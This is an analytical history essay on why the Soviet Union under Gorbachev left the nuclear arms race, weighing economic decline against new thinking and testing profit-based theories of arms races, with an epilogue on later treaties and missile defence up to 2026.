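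In a 1994 article, reprinted in his *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations*, Thomas Risse traces common security and reasonable sufficiency partly to Western contacts with reformers in the Soviet foreign-policy institutes. These reformers exchanged ideas with arms-control supporters in the United States and with peace researchers and left-of-centre parties in Western Europe. The meetings between Soviet and American physicists about SDI were part of this exchange. Gorbachev had few fixed views on security and needed a coherent policy, so he was open to the reformers' ideas.

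The Soviet armed forces had reached some of the same conclusions independently of Western peace researchers. General Staff studies had shown by 1972 that a Soviet advance would collapse on a nuclear battlefield. Yet according to Savranskaya and Blanton, official war plans still had Czechoslovak troops reaching Dijon, in eastern France, in nine days. Party doctrine taught that socialism would win any war with capitalism, so planners had to write scenarios that ended in victory. In the same years, some senior officers came to think the Soviet Union should stop matching the American arsenal weapon for weapon, a view close to what Gorbachev later called reasonable sufficiency.

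Most of the ideas were available by 1982, but Soviet policy hardly changed for several years. Risse explains this by how each country made decisions. In the Soviet Union the state controlled nearly everything, and people with new ideas had no influence unless they reached the very top, but once they convinced the General Secretary they needed few other allies. In the United States it was easy to get a hearing but hard to build a winning coalition, and supporters of common security moved Reagan and Bush only to cautious support for Gorbachev. In West Germany the main parties had accepted common security before Gorbachev did, which helps explain why Germans welcomed his policy so warmly.

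In Risse's explanation, the influence of the ideas depends heavily on the leader. This seems right for the Soviet case, though it means the Western contacts mattered less than the succession of March 1985. Arbatov gave Andropov's government access to the Palme Commission's argument, but it still walked out of the missile talks a year later.

### New people in senior posts

In July 1985 Gorbachev moved Gromyko, foreign minister since 1957, to the largely ceremonial post of head of state and replaced him with Eduard Shevardnadze, the party leader of Georgia, who had almost no diplomatic experience. He brought in Alexander Yakovlev, whom he had befriended in 1983 when Yakovlev was ambassador to Canada, and made Anatoly Chernyaev his foreign-policy assistant early in 1986. Within his first year he replaced 14 of the 23 department heads in the party's central secretariat.

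These appointments changed the advice that reached the leadership. Vitalii Kataev, a defence-industry official, told interviewers after the Cold War that the defence minister and the two party secretaries responsible for defence and the arms industry had decided to deploy the SS-20. They consulted no outside experts, and the missile design bureaus and factories pushed hard for it. By contrast, before the Politburo separated the SS-20s from SDI in 1987, Yakovlev wrote a memorandum on how the decision would look in Washington and Western Europe. Civilian researchers also gained influence over military questions that officers had long controlled. Lambeth's *Is Soviet Defense Policy Becoming Civilianized?* (1990), a RAND study paid for by the Pentagon, examined this shift.

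The new leaders worked out their ideas gradually after taking office. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, even Shevardnadze and Yakovlev did not completely give up the old stereotypes until 1988 or 1989, and both thought Gorbachev was slower to change than they were. The political scientist Janice Gross Stein describes Gorbachev as learning from Soviet specialists, from foreign leaders and by trial and error. That fits the record, since he approved the programme to match SDI in his fourth month in office and abandoned it over the next two years.

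Gorbachev was a new leader, but the proposals he used often came from men who had served Brezhnev, not only from new thinkers. The General Staff wrote the abolition plan, and Gromyko and Ligachev led the argument for untying the package.

### Mathias Rust and the defence ministry

On 28 May 1987 Mathias Rust, an eighteen-year-old West German, flew a small Cessna from Helsinki to Moscow and landed beside Red Square. Soviet air defences noticed the plane but mistook it for a Soviet one. Gorbachev and Sergei Sokolov, the defence minister, were in East Berlin, where the Warsaw Pact was declaring that its military doctrine was purely defensive. When they returned, Gorbachev dismissed Sokolov and the head of the air defence forces.

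Rust's flight gave Gorbachev a reason to remove Sokolov that had nothing to do with arms control. Dismissing him for opposing the Oka concession might have made him a martyr, but nobody could easily defend a minister whose forces had let a teenager land a plane outside the Kremlin.

The affair cannot explain the main INF concessions, because Gorbachev had already separated the INF talks from SDI in February and given up the Oka missile in April. It did make the later stages easier, including the July decision to scrap the remaining missiles in Asia. Gorbachev seems to have wanted a minister who would obey, and he did not use the affair to install a reformer. Dmitry Yazov, the new defense minister, was a career soldier with conventional views who joined the coup against him in 1991.

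### The officers and the cuts of 1988

Historians disagree about how far Gorbachev consulted the military over his largest unilateral step, the cut of 500,000 men. Savranskaya and Blanton write that he decided with a very small group of advisers, that the officers had no part in the real decision, and that the Politburo never discussed the full numbers. But in the minutes of 27 and 28 December 1988, held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Gorbachev recalls that the Defence Council and the Politburo had discussed a cut of 500,000. Yazov adds that the Defence Council had made a decision on the withdrawals on 9 November, four weeks before Gorbachev announced the cut. Yazov later told an interviewer that the ministry had supplied the data. Most likely, Gorbachev chose the policy with his advisers in late October and then brought in the generals to work out how to carry it out.

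The day after that Defence Council decision, Chernyaev warned Gorbachev to expect opposition. He advised him to present the cuts so that officers would feel they had shared in them, and to prepare for the many who would have to retire early and move into temporary housing. Gorbachev never fully followed this advice. Savranskaya and Blanton think this neglect fed the anger that led some officers towards the 1991 coup. Gorbachev told the Politburo in December that younger officers must not start to wonder whether it was worth staying in the army.

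At the same meeting Shevardnadze accused the Ministry of Defence of weakening Gorbachev's promise in New York that the forces remaining in Eastern Europe would have an unequivocally defensive structure. In its draft resolution, the ministry committed them only to a "more defensive" posture. The army could satisfy that wording by withdrawing some tanks, without reorganising its divisions to make them bad at attacking, as Gorbachev's promise required. Yazov did propose a real change, which was to take tank regiments out of the tank divisions staying in East Germany and keep the motorised infantry.

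They also quarrelled over how much parliament should know. Shevardnadze wanted the Supreme Soviet, the legislature that Gorbachev was about to reform, to see actual military plans, since it could not otherwise judge the budget. Yazov answered that the Defence Council should consider everything first and that "not everybody should know everything". Gorbachev called the dispute a misunderstanding and said the Americans also kept many things behind closed doors. Yazov later claimed that there had been "no conflict whatsoever" between the political leaders and the military, but in this record he accepted the cuts and resisted much of what new thinkers wanted to attach to them.

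Sergei Akhromeyev resigned as chief of the General Staff that December, and the news came out on the day of the UN speech. Soviet spokesmen cited his health, while many Western reporters assumed he was protesting the cuts. The evidence for a protest is mixed. In his memoirs he claimed to have been one of the first to promote unilateral cuts and a more defensive army, although the political scientist Matthew Evangelista doubts this. He also stayed on as Gorbachev's military adviser. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, his later complaint was that the West was too slow to reciprocate.

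### Did the ideas follow the decline?

Political scientists who emphasise ideas usually describe one of two processes. In some accounts, a crisis discredits old policies and people with new ideas offer replacements. In others, leaders learn from experience and change their beliefs or even their goals. Robert English's *Russia and the Idea of the West* is about the Soviet intellectuals who developed new thinking. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* and Risse's article give more weight to networks that crossed borders.

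Brooks and Wohlforth object that these accounts treat ideas as an independent cause without checking whether economic decline produced the new ideas or at least made them persuasive. They find that Ligachev, Ryzhkov and many conservative officials accepted Gorbachev's picture of the crisis and had no general alternative to retrenchment, by which they mean cutting the cost of foreign and military commitments.

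Some of the testimony that the Soviet Union could not sustain the arms race comes from officials who are hard to dismiss as Gorbachev's admirers. Yazov, interviewed in 1999, said that the Soviet Union "simply lacked the power" to oppose all the NATO countries combined. Akhromeyev and the diplomat Georgy Kornienko wrote that the country had exhausted the economic means for military confrontation by 1985. Igor Belousov, who headed the Military-Industrial Commission from 1988, told colleagues that "we need START like we need bread and water" and that the Soviet Union could accept terms worse than a two-to-one disadvantage.

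Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary for the defence industry, tried to resist. He sent Gorbachev, who put defence at 20 per cent of output, a memorandum arguing that it took less than 12 per cent. Few officials supported him, and he later conceded that the figure might have been 15 per cent. Brooks and Wohlforth infer that his argument was not credible. Neither Baklanov nor Gorbachev had reliable figures, however, so Baklanov may have failed because he was arguing against the General Secretary.

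Most of this testimony also comes from 1988 or later, or from memoirs. It shows that the old guard had accepted the need for savings by the time of the troop cuts. The important exception is Akhromeyev's remark to Shultz at the Washington summit in December 1987 that his country was in trouble and could not stay isolated, and that "that is why we made such a lopsided deal on INF". This is the best evidence that economic weakness influenced the missile treaty. But he said this ten months after the Politburo meeting that untied the package, and the notes of that meeting contain no mention of cost. The remark and the notes are consistent if economic trouble made the leaders want better relations with the West, while a changed view of the danger convinced them that they could safely give up the missiles.

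English set out his objections in 2002, and Brooks and Wohlforth's rejoinder, *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research* (2002), quotes them at length. English accepted that decline was necessary for the reforms to begin, and that economic necessity was Gorbachev's best argument with men like Ligachev, but he denied that decline was enough. He argued that old thinkers had obstructed arms control where they could, and that Gorbachev had needed great political skill to get past them. He also suspected that Yazov had supported the cuts to protect his career, and that other conservatives had reason to hide the alternatives they had once favoured.

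Brooks and Wohlforth replied that they had never called retrenchment inevitable, only the most likely response to decline. They also drew counterevidence from English's own source on Yazov, a biography by a fellow officer. When Yazov became defense minister, he ordered a history of Russian military reforms since the sixteenth century, and the reform that impressed him most was the deep troop cut after Russia's defeat in the Crimean War. He gave his colleagues mainly economic arguments for Gorbachev's cuts. Brooks and Wohlforth conceded English's point that their argument was about how new thinking became policy and did not explain where it came from.

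Much then depends on whether conservatives had an alternative. English pointed to General Makhmut Gareev, a former deputy chief of the General Staff, who said that he and his superior, Nikolai Ogarkov, had wanted to drop costly Third World allies, stay out of Afghanistan and stop copying every American weapon. Brooks and Wohlforth noted that, in the same interview, Gareev said the two had also wanted a smaller army, fewer troops in Eastern Europe, no aircraft carriers and three armed services instead of five. They argue that this was a conservative version of retrenchment and went further than anything Gorbachev had carried out by 1988. Gareev also wanted a crash programme in military technology, though about 80 per cent of Soviet spending on science already went to the military.

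That is a strong reply to English, but it uses "retrenchment" for two very different policies. Gareev would have cut the army to compete better in advanced weapons. Gorbachev cut it while offering to abolish nuclear weapons and accepting unequal treaties. Both policies would have saved money, but only Gorbachev's was an exit from the arms race. Brooks and Wohlforth acknowledge that ideas may matter more for specific decisions than for the general direction of policy. The INF Treaty and the choice of which divisions to withdraw were decisions of that kind.

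More documents could still change the balance of evidence. The table lists what each side would hope to find and what historians have found so far.

| Subject | Would favour economic causes | Would favour ideas | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives' plans | Papers showing that they also proposed leaving the arms race | A workable plan to keep competing | Gareev's mixture of cuts and new technology; Baklanov's memorandum |
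| Timing | Concessions that deepen as the economy worsens | Major concessions before the crisis, or early plans for them | Missile concessions came before the worst of the crisis, troop and budget cuts after it began |
| Private arguments | Leaders justify concessions by their savings | Leaders justify them by a smaller danger of war or the need for trust | European opinion and a low risk of war in February 1987; mostly the economy in November 1988 |
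| Source of proposals | Officials with different views reach the same proposal separately | A proposal passes from reformers to Gorbachev to a decision | Yakovlev's memorandum on the package, but also the General Staff's abolition plan |

Gorbachev gave evidence for both sides at a Politburo meeting in December 1988. He told his colleagues that Americans who explained his initiatives by a crisis of communism had "some grain of realism", but only some. He said the leaders "had something different in mind", although they had naturally considered internal needs too. Later in the meeting he admitted that the government could not plan the economy without the unilateral cuts. Since the discussion was secret, he had little reason to shape his remarks for foreigners.

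### Would another leader have done the same?

Risse's main evidence against an economic explanation is that the Andropov and Chernenko governments faced similarly gloomy economic conditions, yet left the talks and sped up the production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Gorbachev's policy on INF contrasts sharply with theirs, but only from some months after he took office.

| Leader | Policy on INF |
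|---|---|
| Andropov, 1983 | Offers to keep about 140 SS-20s facing Western Europe if NATO cancels its missiles; walks out when it does not |
| Chernenko, 1984–85 | Agrees to new talks that link INF, strategic arms and space; missile positions unchanged |
| Gorbachev, early 1985 | Opens the Geneva talks with essentially the positions of 1983 |
| Gorbachev, 1986–87 | Proposes eliminating the missiles in Europe, drops the link to SDI, then accepts abolition worldwide |

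Comparing Gorbachev with his predecessors does not isolate the effect of a new leader, because other conditions changed too. By 1987 the oil price had collapsed, and the Pershing missiles were in West Germany, so Gorbachev had more to gain from a deal than Andropov. Andropov and Chernenko each led the country for little more than a year, and both were seriously ill for much of it. Savranskaya and Blanton blame the leaders' incapacity for growing paranoia and inertia. A healthy Andropov might have returned to the talks sooner. He also advanced Gorbachev's career and wanted him as his successor.

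In 1985 Gorbachev behaved much as Chernenko might have done, except that he planned to spend more on defence. He stood out for how quickly he changed his mind over the next two years, after meeting Reagan twice, appointing new advisers and seeing the Chernobyl disaster, which he treated as a warning about nuclear war.

Several other men could have become general secretary instead of Gorbachev. Observers at the time most often mentioned Viktor Grishin, the 70-year-old party chief of Moscow, and Grigory Romanov, the party secretary who oversaw the defence industry. Nothing in either man's career suggests that he wanted a new policy on arms, and Romanov owed much of his standing to the ministries that were proposing a Soviet SDI. But that does not prove that Romanov would have chosen differently in 1985, because Gorbachev himself approved the ministries' programme two weeks after forcing Romanov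 out at the start of July.

The Politburo chose Gorbachev because it wanted someone vigorous after three leaders had died in less than two and a half years, not because of his views on security. Gromyko nominated him and the vote was unanimous, but few members imagined how far he would go. Soviet decline helped to produce the change of leader, since the worries that made reform seem necessary also made a younger man attractive. Patman argues that Soviet society generally recognised the need for reform by the early 1980s, and that Gorbachev "uncorked" change that was already building up. This is convincing about reform at home, but a leader could have responded to that pressure as the Chinese Communist Party did, by changing the economy and keeping political control. Gorbachev could also have returned to the détente of the 1970s, as Risse notes, and won a pause in the competition with much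 smaller concessions.

An invented example shows why nobody can assign the leader a fixed share of the credit. Suppose the chance of a Soviet exit from the arms race by 1989 was 5 per cent with a healthy economy and a conventional leader, 30 per cent with economic decline alone, 20 per cent with a new thinker alone, and 80 per cent with both. The new thinker adds 50 percentage points if the economy is declining but only 15 if it is healthy. Both figures correctly measure his contribution, and they differ because each cause made the other more effective. Economic trouble made it easier to persuade conservatives to accept new thinking, and new thinking made an exit acceptable to leaders who might otherwise have looked for cheaper ways to compete.

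Some of these decisions probably depended on Gorbachev more than others. Almost any Soviet leader might have dropped the copy of SDI, because cheaper countermeasures were available and the industry could work on them instead. Most would eventually have had to restrain the military budget, and Gareev's proposals suggest that a conservative government might have cut the army too. Grishin or Romanov seem much less likely to have given up the SS-20s without limits on SDI, accepted foreign inspectors at missile sites, or withdrawn tank divisions from East Germany while NATO gave nothing in return. The Oka concession depended most on Gorbachev and Shevardnadze, who kept the chief of the General Staff out of the room when they made it.

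## What does the case say about profit as a cause of arms races?

The Soviet Union had no private arms companies, because the state owned the plants. It still competed with the United States for decades, spent a larger share of its output on defence, and found it hard to stop. A country can therefore take part in an arms race without private shareholders who profit from it. It is harder to say whether profit drove the American side, and so indirectly the Soviet one.

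### Three explanations

The belief that profit causes arms races has a strong and a weak form. Lenin's followers held the strong form, that capitalism itself produces militarism and war. In the weak form, arms companies join with military officers and politicians to make governments buy more weapons than they need. Harrison (2001), in *Soviet Industry and the Red Army Under Stalin*, traces this idea to the sociologist C. Wright Mills and to Dwight Eisenhower's farewell address in January 1961, where he warned against the influence of a "military-industrial complex".

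Other people think rivalry is enough to cause an arms race, since each government arms because it fears the other and would do so whoever owned the factories. Another explanation is that ministries and design bureaus, even without shareholders, argue for new programmes to keep their budgets, staff and standing. These causes can work together, but each leads to different expectations about the Soviet Union.

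| Main cause | Entering the race | Staying in it | Leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private profit | A state without private arms makers should be slower to start | It should spend less than capitalist states do | Stopping should be easy, since no owners lose money |
| Rivalry | Ownership should matter little | Spending should follow the perceived danger | Exit should come when leaders see less danger |
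| Organisational interest | Ministries should lobby as firms do | Factories should go on producing weapons that nobody needs | Leaders should have to overrule or weaken the ministries |

### Lobbying without shareholders

Harrison explains why state agencies lobby. Governments buy weapons in secret and as insurance against wars whose likelihood nobody can calculate, and designers know better than the officials who pay them whether a project is any good. The Soviet state also tended to cover overspending, and the military had priority when planners rationed materials, so arms ministries could put more effort into lobbying than civilian ones and expect more in return. The extra resources made it easier for managers to meet their plan targets.

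Lobbyists do best when they work together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten design bureaus compete for a project whose budget exceeds its true cost by 100 million roubles. If they have equal chances, each can justify spending up to 10 million to win, and if all of them spend that much, they use up the whole surplus. Two bureaus that secretly cooperate can save some of that money.

Harrison asks whether the army and industry combined in this way under Stalin, and describes their relationship as a prisoners' dilemma, in which two parties would gain by cooperating but each does better by cheating. If both ask for a large weapons programme, each gains one point at the dictator's expense. But if the army asks for a large budget and industry settles for a low production target, weapons become scarce, so factories can raise prices and lower quality. Industry then gains two points and the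 army loses one. The army can cheat industry in a similar way, so both cheat and neither gains anything.

Stalin also moved officials between posts to stop them from forming ties. After his death they kept their posts longer, and Dmitri Ustinov rose from running the armaments industry to become defence minister over a career of more than forty years. Harrison thinks the term "military-industrial complex" may fit this later period better.

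*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports, from a Pentagon contractor's interviews with former Soviet officers and officials, that the arms industry in those years delivered more weapons than the armed services had asked for, including some they did not want. Design bureaus produced several intercontinental missiles for the same task, and when critics proposed fewer types, defence-industry officials objected that people would lose their jobs. Kataev told the interviewers about a factory director who asked Ustinov to take a few dozen more missiles. When Ustinov wondered what he would do with them, the director asked how else he was to feed his workers, and Ustinov took the missiles.

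Some of the interviewees were staff officers who had lost arguments with the industry and had a reason to blame it. Andrew Marshall, whose Pentagon office sponsored the study, doubted that industry had played such a large part in setting the size of Soviet forces. Nearly all the Soviet interviewees also said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike, so their fear of it was real as well.

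### How the explanations fit the Soviet record

Rivalry and organisational interest both contributed to the July 1985 decision to match SDI. The leadership was responding to an American programme, and Podvig shows that the ministries used that programme to secure projects they already had.

The heavier Soviet defence burden counts against the profit explanation, but it does not prove that lobbying was to blame, since a smaller economy had to spend a larger share of its output to match American forces. Harrison notes that dictatorships also tend to spend more on defence than democracies. One theory is that elected leaders have less reason to pay for security that their successors will enjoy, because they may soon lose office.

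Earlier Soviet history gives more support to rivalry as a cause of arms races. Defence spending rose from 2 per cent of national income in 1928 to 6 per cent in 1937 and 15 per cent in 1940, as Germany rearmed and war came closer. The state owned the arms factories throughout. In 1913, when the Russian Empire still had private arms makers, the share was 5 per cent, not much less than in 1937.

Ownership of the Soviet arms industry did not change between Brezhnev and Gorbachev, so it cannot explain why policy did. A defender of the profit explanation might point out that Gorbachev had no shareholders to protest when he dropped the Soviet copy of SDI within about two years, but Brezhnev had none either, and the arms race continued under him.

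Gorbachev's view of the danger changed even though the Pershings were still in West Germany. This fits the rivalry explanation only if rivalry depends on what leaders believe about the other side as well as on its weapons.

Snyder (1988) argued that the radical change in Soviet military policy happened largely because the military had lost its powerful place in the ruling coalition. Organisational interest would lead us to expect this. Snyder also thought that Gorbachev and his aides still saw America as innately hostile, but believed that Soviet restraint and concessions could defuse its aggressiveness.

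### Gorbachev's speech of November 1987

Gorbachev discussed the profit theory on 2 November 1987 in a speech for the seventieth anniversary of the October Revolution, the text of which appears in *October and Perestroika*. He began with the orthodox position that imperialism was "the major source of the war threat" and that outside forces could not change the nature of a social system. Then he asked whether capitalism could function and grow without militarism. If it could not, he was deluding himself by inviting Western governments to plan how to convert their arms factories to civilian work.

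His main evidence was the post-war "economic miracle" in Japan, West Germany and Italy, which grew rapidly while spending very little on their armed forces. He admitted that they returned to militarism when the miracle ended, but asked how far the laws of monopoly capitalism explained this. He suggested that they might also have been following the "contagious example" of the American military-industrial complex, seeking prestige, or backing their business in the Third World with force. Whatever the reasons, he said, these economies had for a time grown quickly without large military budgets.

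He then cited the United States as an example of the cost of militarism. He said military spending had seemed to stimulate the American economy at first but had led to an enormous national debt, and he called the previous month's stock market crash a grave warning. Later in the speech he said that the West could convert its arms industry to civilian work with existing technology, but that its ruling class would have to choose to do so.

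Gorbachev only partly revised Soviet theory. He no longer treated militarism as essential to capitalism, but he still blamed capitalism for the danger of war, said that time would answer his questions, and promised to keep Soviet defences strong enough to prevent Western military superiority.

His examples, Japan, West Germany and Italy, all had American protection, so the United States bore part of the cost of their security. They show that a capitalist economy can grow without large forces of its own, but not that all capitalist states could disarm together. Arms companies might also lobby for contracts even in an economy that could easily do without them.

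### China and the United States

China announced a large troop cut before the Soviet Union did. On 19 April 1985, less than six weeks after Gorbachev took office, the Communist Party leader Hu Yaobang said that China would demobilise one million troops. Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, said the cut was meant to save money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Troop Cut to Save Money, Deng Says*. DefenceTalk reports that the armed forces shrank from 4.238 million to 3.235 million by 1987, a cut of nearly a quarter.

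Deng (1985), in *Speech At An Enlarged Meeting of the Military Commission*, also gave a strategic reason for postponing modern weapons until the economy had grown. The leadership had once believed that war was inevitable and imminent, and had moved factories into the mountains and hidden some in caves. It now expected no large war for a fairly long time, because neither superpower dared to start one.

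This supports the prediction that states cut when they see less danger, although Deng put at least as much weight on the economy. The cut was not a full exit from the arms race, because Deng thought a smaller army would fight better and planned to spend more on equipment later, much as General Gareev wanted to do in the Soviet Union.

The United States had private arms makers and also cut its defence spending. The Mercatus Center's *US Federal Budget Restraint in the 1990s* reports that defence spending fell from 5.2 per cent of output in 1990 to 3.0 per cent in 2000, and that the cuts had broad support in both parties. Spending on new weapons and research had been falling faster than the budget as a whole since 1985, according to Air Force Magazine's *Defense Spending* (2000). Arms companies compete for this money, so if they had controlled the budget, they should have been able to protect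 it better than the rest.

| Country | Owner of most arms plants | Cut | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1985–87 | State | One million troops, nearly a quarter | Less danger of war, priority for the economy |
| Soviet Union, announced 1988–89 | State | 500,000 troops, about a tenth; 14.2 per cent of military spending | Economic crisis, a new view of security |
| United States, 1990–2000 | Private companies | From 5.2 to 3.0 per cent of output | End of the Cold War, budget deficits |

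The American decline began before the Cold War ended, but the end of the Cold War probably helped it continue for 13 years, the longest fall since the Second World War.

The United States remained heavily armed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, its military spending fell by a third in real terms in the 1990s, but its share of the world total fell by only six percentage points because Russia and others were also cutting. US spending rose sharply after the terrorist attacks of 2001. EconoFact reported that by 2024 it was higher in real terms than at any point in the Cold War, though low as a share of national income. The rise followed a new threat, but it also brought arms companies new orders.

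### Was Moscow only answering a capitalist rival?

Supporters of the profit explanation can reply that the Soviet Union raced only because a capitalist rival did. On this view, American companies and their political allies kept producing new weapons and Moscow had to respond, so profit caused both sides to race even though only the American side earned any. The history of SDI gives this some support, and most of the Soviet officials the Pentagon's contractor interviewed said that their country developed new weapons mainly in reaction to American ones. But the contractor judged that the Soviet missile build-up would probably have gone ahead whatever the United States did, largely because the industry wanted steady production. Marshall's doubts about the industry's influence apply to this judgement too.

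Relations between communist states are a better test. If only capitalism made states arm, China and the Soviet Union should have had no reason to arm against each other. Yet Deng recalled that China had formed a "strategic line of defence" from Japan to Europe to the United States against the Soviet threat. China had sided with the leading capitalist power against another socialist state. One could still argue that the capitalist world had made both militaristic, but it is hard to see what evidence would count against that claim.

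The Soviet case cannot settle whether profit or rivalry started the arms race. The Soviet Union always had capitalist rivals, so nobody can observe how it would have behaved without them, and Soviet records cannot show why Americans built their weapons. But if profit drove the United States and fear of the United States drove the Soviet Union, the profit explanation still depends on rivalry, because fear was enough to keep a state without private arms makers arming for decades. Nationalising the arms industry in one country would therefore not by itself take that country out of a race.

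### What central control did

A few people decided Soviet policy, including on the SS-20s and the Oka missile, so it could change quickly. China's leaders had similar power. In 1984 Deng told officers that the army should put the country's development ahead of its own interests. The following year, according to the CIA, he and his allies retired nine Politburo members associated with the military and cut the military's share of Central Committee seats to a record low of 16 per cent.

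Soviet and foreign supporters of disarmament had benefited from central control too. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, finds that when the political system opened up after 1989, these supporters could campaign more freely but achieved less.

The same concentration of power had let the arms race run without any public check. According to Burr and Savranskaya, as Brezhnev's health failed from the early 1970s, decisions about strategic missiles passed largely to the industry that built them, and the Defence Council mostly approved what the industry's chiefs wanted. In 1985 Gorbachev's leadership secretly approved the programme to match SDI. American arms companies had to win votes in Congress, which refused some of what Reagan wanted, but the Soviet legislature had no power to refuse.

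## Did the exit last, and what did it cost?

The deep cuts in nuclear weapons have lasted for more than 30 years, but the main treaties that limited missiles and missile defences have ended, and the United States is again working on interceptors in space. The exit angered Soviet officers and arms-industry chiefs, some of whom tried to remove Gorbachev in August 1991. There is much stronger evidence that the cuts helped end the confrontation with the West than that they helped destroy the Soviet Union.

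### What is left of the arsenals

The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to NNSA, the agency that builds and maintains them. It still held 22,217 when the Berlin Wall fell in late 1989. The Soviet peak is less certain. Carnegie Endowment (2005) puts it at over 40,700 in 1986, the year of the Reykjavik summit, but Viktor Mikhailov, the head of Russia's atomic energy ministry, later spoke of 45,000, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*. The table uses the lower Soviet figure and 2026 estimates from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025).

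| | Soviet Union, then Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | over 40,700 (1986) | 31,255 (1967) |
| Military stockpile, 2026 | about 4,400 | about 3,700 |
| Retired and awaiting dismantlement, 2026 | about 1,020 | about 1,340 |

The United States and Russia each have nearly 90 percent fewer usable warheads than at their peaks. Most of the reduction came in the 1990s, after Gorbachev left office, so his successors and two American presidents carried out much of what he had begun.

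The decline in nuclear warheads is now nearly over. The world total still falls each year, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they retired long ago. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the number of warheads available for use rose by about 130 in the year to January 2026. Part of that rise comes from a new assessment of Russian forces rather than new weapons.

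### The countermeasures that survived

Gorbachev's government stopped copying SDI but kept working on ways to defeat it, and several of those projects outlived the Soviet Union. According to Podvig, three reached flight tests by 1990: the Albatros gliding warhead and the anti-satellite weapons Naryad-V and IS-MU.

Albatros began partly as a way to rescue its design bureau, NPO Mashinostroyeniya, the only Soviet missile bureau without a new intercontinental missile in development. The leadership approved the project on 9 February 1987, less than three weeks before Gorbachev stopped making a treaty on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI. It cancelled the missile in 1989, but the bureau kept the glider and flew it several times between 1990 and 1992. Russia tested the glider again in February 2004 and presented it as part of its answer to new American missile defences.

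The work continued as Project 4202, which analysts generally identify with Avangard, the glider that President Vladimir Putin unveiled in March 2018. In December 2019, Russia announced that the first Avangard regiment was on duty. Its gliders ride on the SS-19, a missile the Soviet Union first deployed in the 1970s.

Universal, a single-warhead missile begun in 1989, had a similar history. The Yuzhnoye bureau in Ukraine had a silo version ready for flight tests by 1991, but the Soviet Union broke up before the missile could fly. The Moscow institute designing the road-mobile version took over the whole project and renamed it Topol-M. Russia placed the first two missiles in silos in 1997 and accepted the first mobile regiment in 2006. Topol-M's successor, Yars, is now one of Russia's main land-based missiles.

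The anti-satellite weapons did less well. Russia retired IS-MU in August 1993, just over two years after it entered service. Naryad-V's upper stage became a commercial space booster, though Podvig thinks Russia could probably revive the weapon.

He concludes that SDI encouraged Soviet investment in missiles, which American planners had hoped it would discourage. The record after 1991 supports this. Countermeasures made the exit cheap and safe, but they left Russia with designs and design bureaus for a later arms race.

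### How the treaties ended

| Treaty | How it ended | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left on 13 June 2002 | It needed defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | The United States suspended it in February 2019 and left on 2 August | Russia had deployed a banned cruise missile, the 9M729 |
| New START, 2010 | It expired in February 2026 | The treaty allowed one extension, which the two sides had used in 2021 |

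In June 1991 Soviet negotiators warned that strategic cuts depended on the ABM Treaty. But when President George W. Bush withdrew from that treaty, Putin called the decision a mistake and said it did not threaten Russian security. Russia kept to START I and renounced only START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but had never entered into force.

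This was close to what Sakharov had recommended in 1987. He predicted that disarmament would make an American defence politically unlikely, and it did for about a decade, until Washington began to worry about North Korea and Iran rather than Moscow.

The end of the INF Treaty was a more direct reversal of Gorbachev's policy. Russia denied that the 9M729 could fly more than 500 km and accused the United States of building launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which had built many missiles in the banned range. Gorbachev wrote in the New York Times that a new arms race had begun. Russia has since fielded the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that can carry several nuclear or conventional warheads. Kristensen and Korda report that Russia has fired the conventional version at Ukraine and deployed the missile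 in Belarus.

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, though it counted each bomber as one warhead. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, which ended the exchange of data. When the treaty expired, Russian officials said they would respect its limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. President Donald Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. But China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

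Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 Geneva statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters found no mention of negotiations on a three-way treaty (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Lotz reported that they set no reductions (*Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, 2026). The Geneva statement had been followed by inspections and numerical limits.

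### Golden Dome

In January 2025 Trump ordered a new national missile defence against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described a narrower goal. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), a stage due by 2028 will connect existing systems to stop strikes by smaller states and surprise attacks on American leaders. A stage due by 2035 is to add newer technology, including beam weapons.

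Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would do everything in Trump's order. The figures cover different systems and periods, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on its plans, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap reflects disagreement about cost.

Twelve companies have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The Reykjavik talks failed over tests of this kind, which no treaty now forbids. Money may be a greater obstacle. Congress provided $5.6 billion for the interceptors in July 2025, but the Senate's Republican leader suggested in September 2026 that the next $18 billion for Golden Dome was unlikely to pass, and the Republicans lost control of Congress that November.

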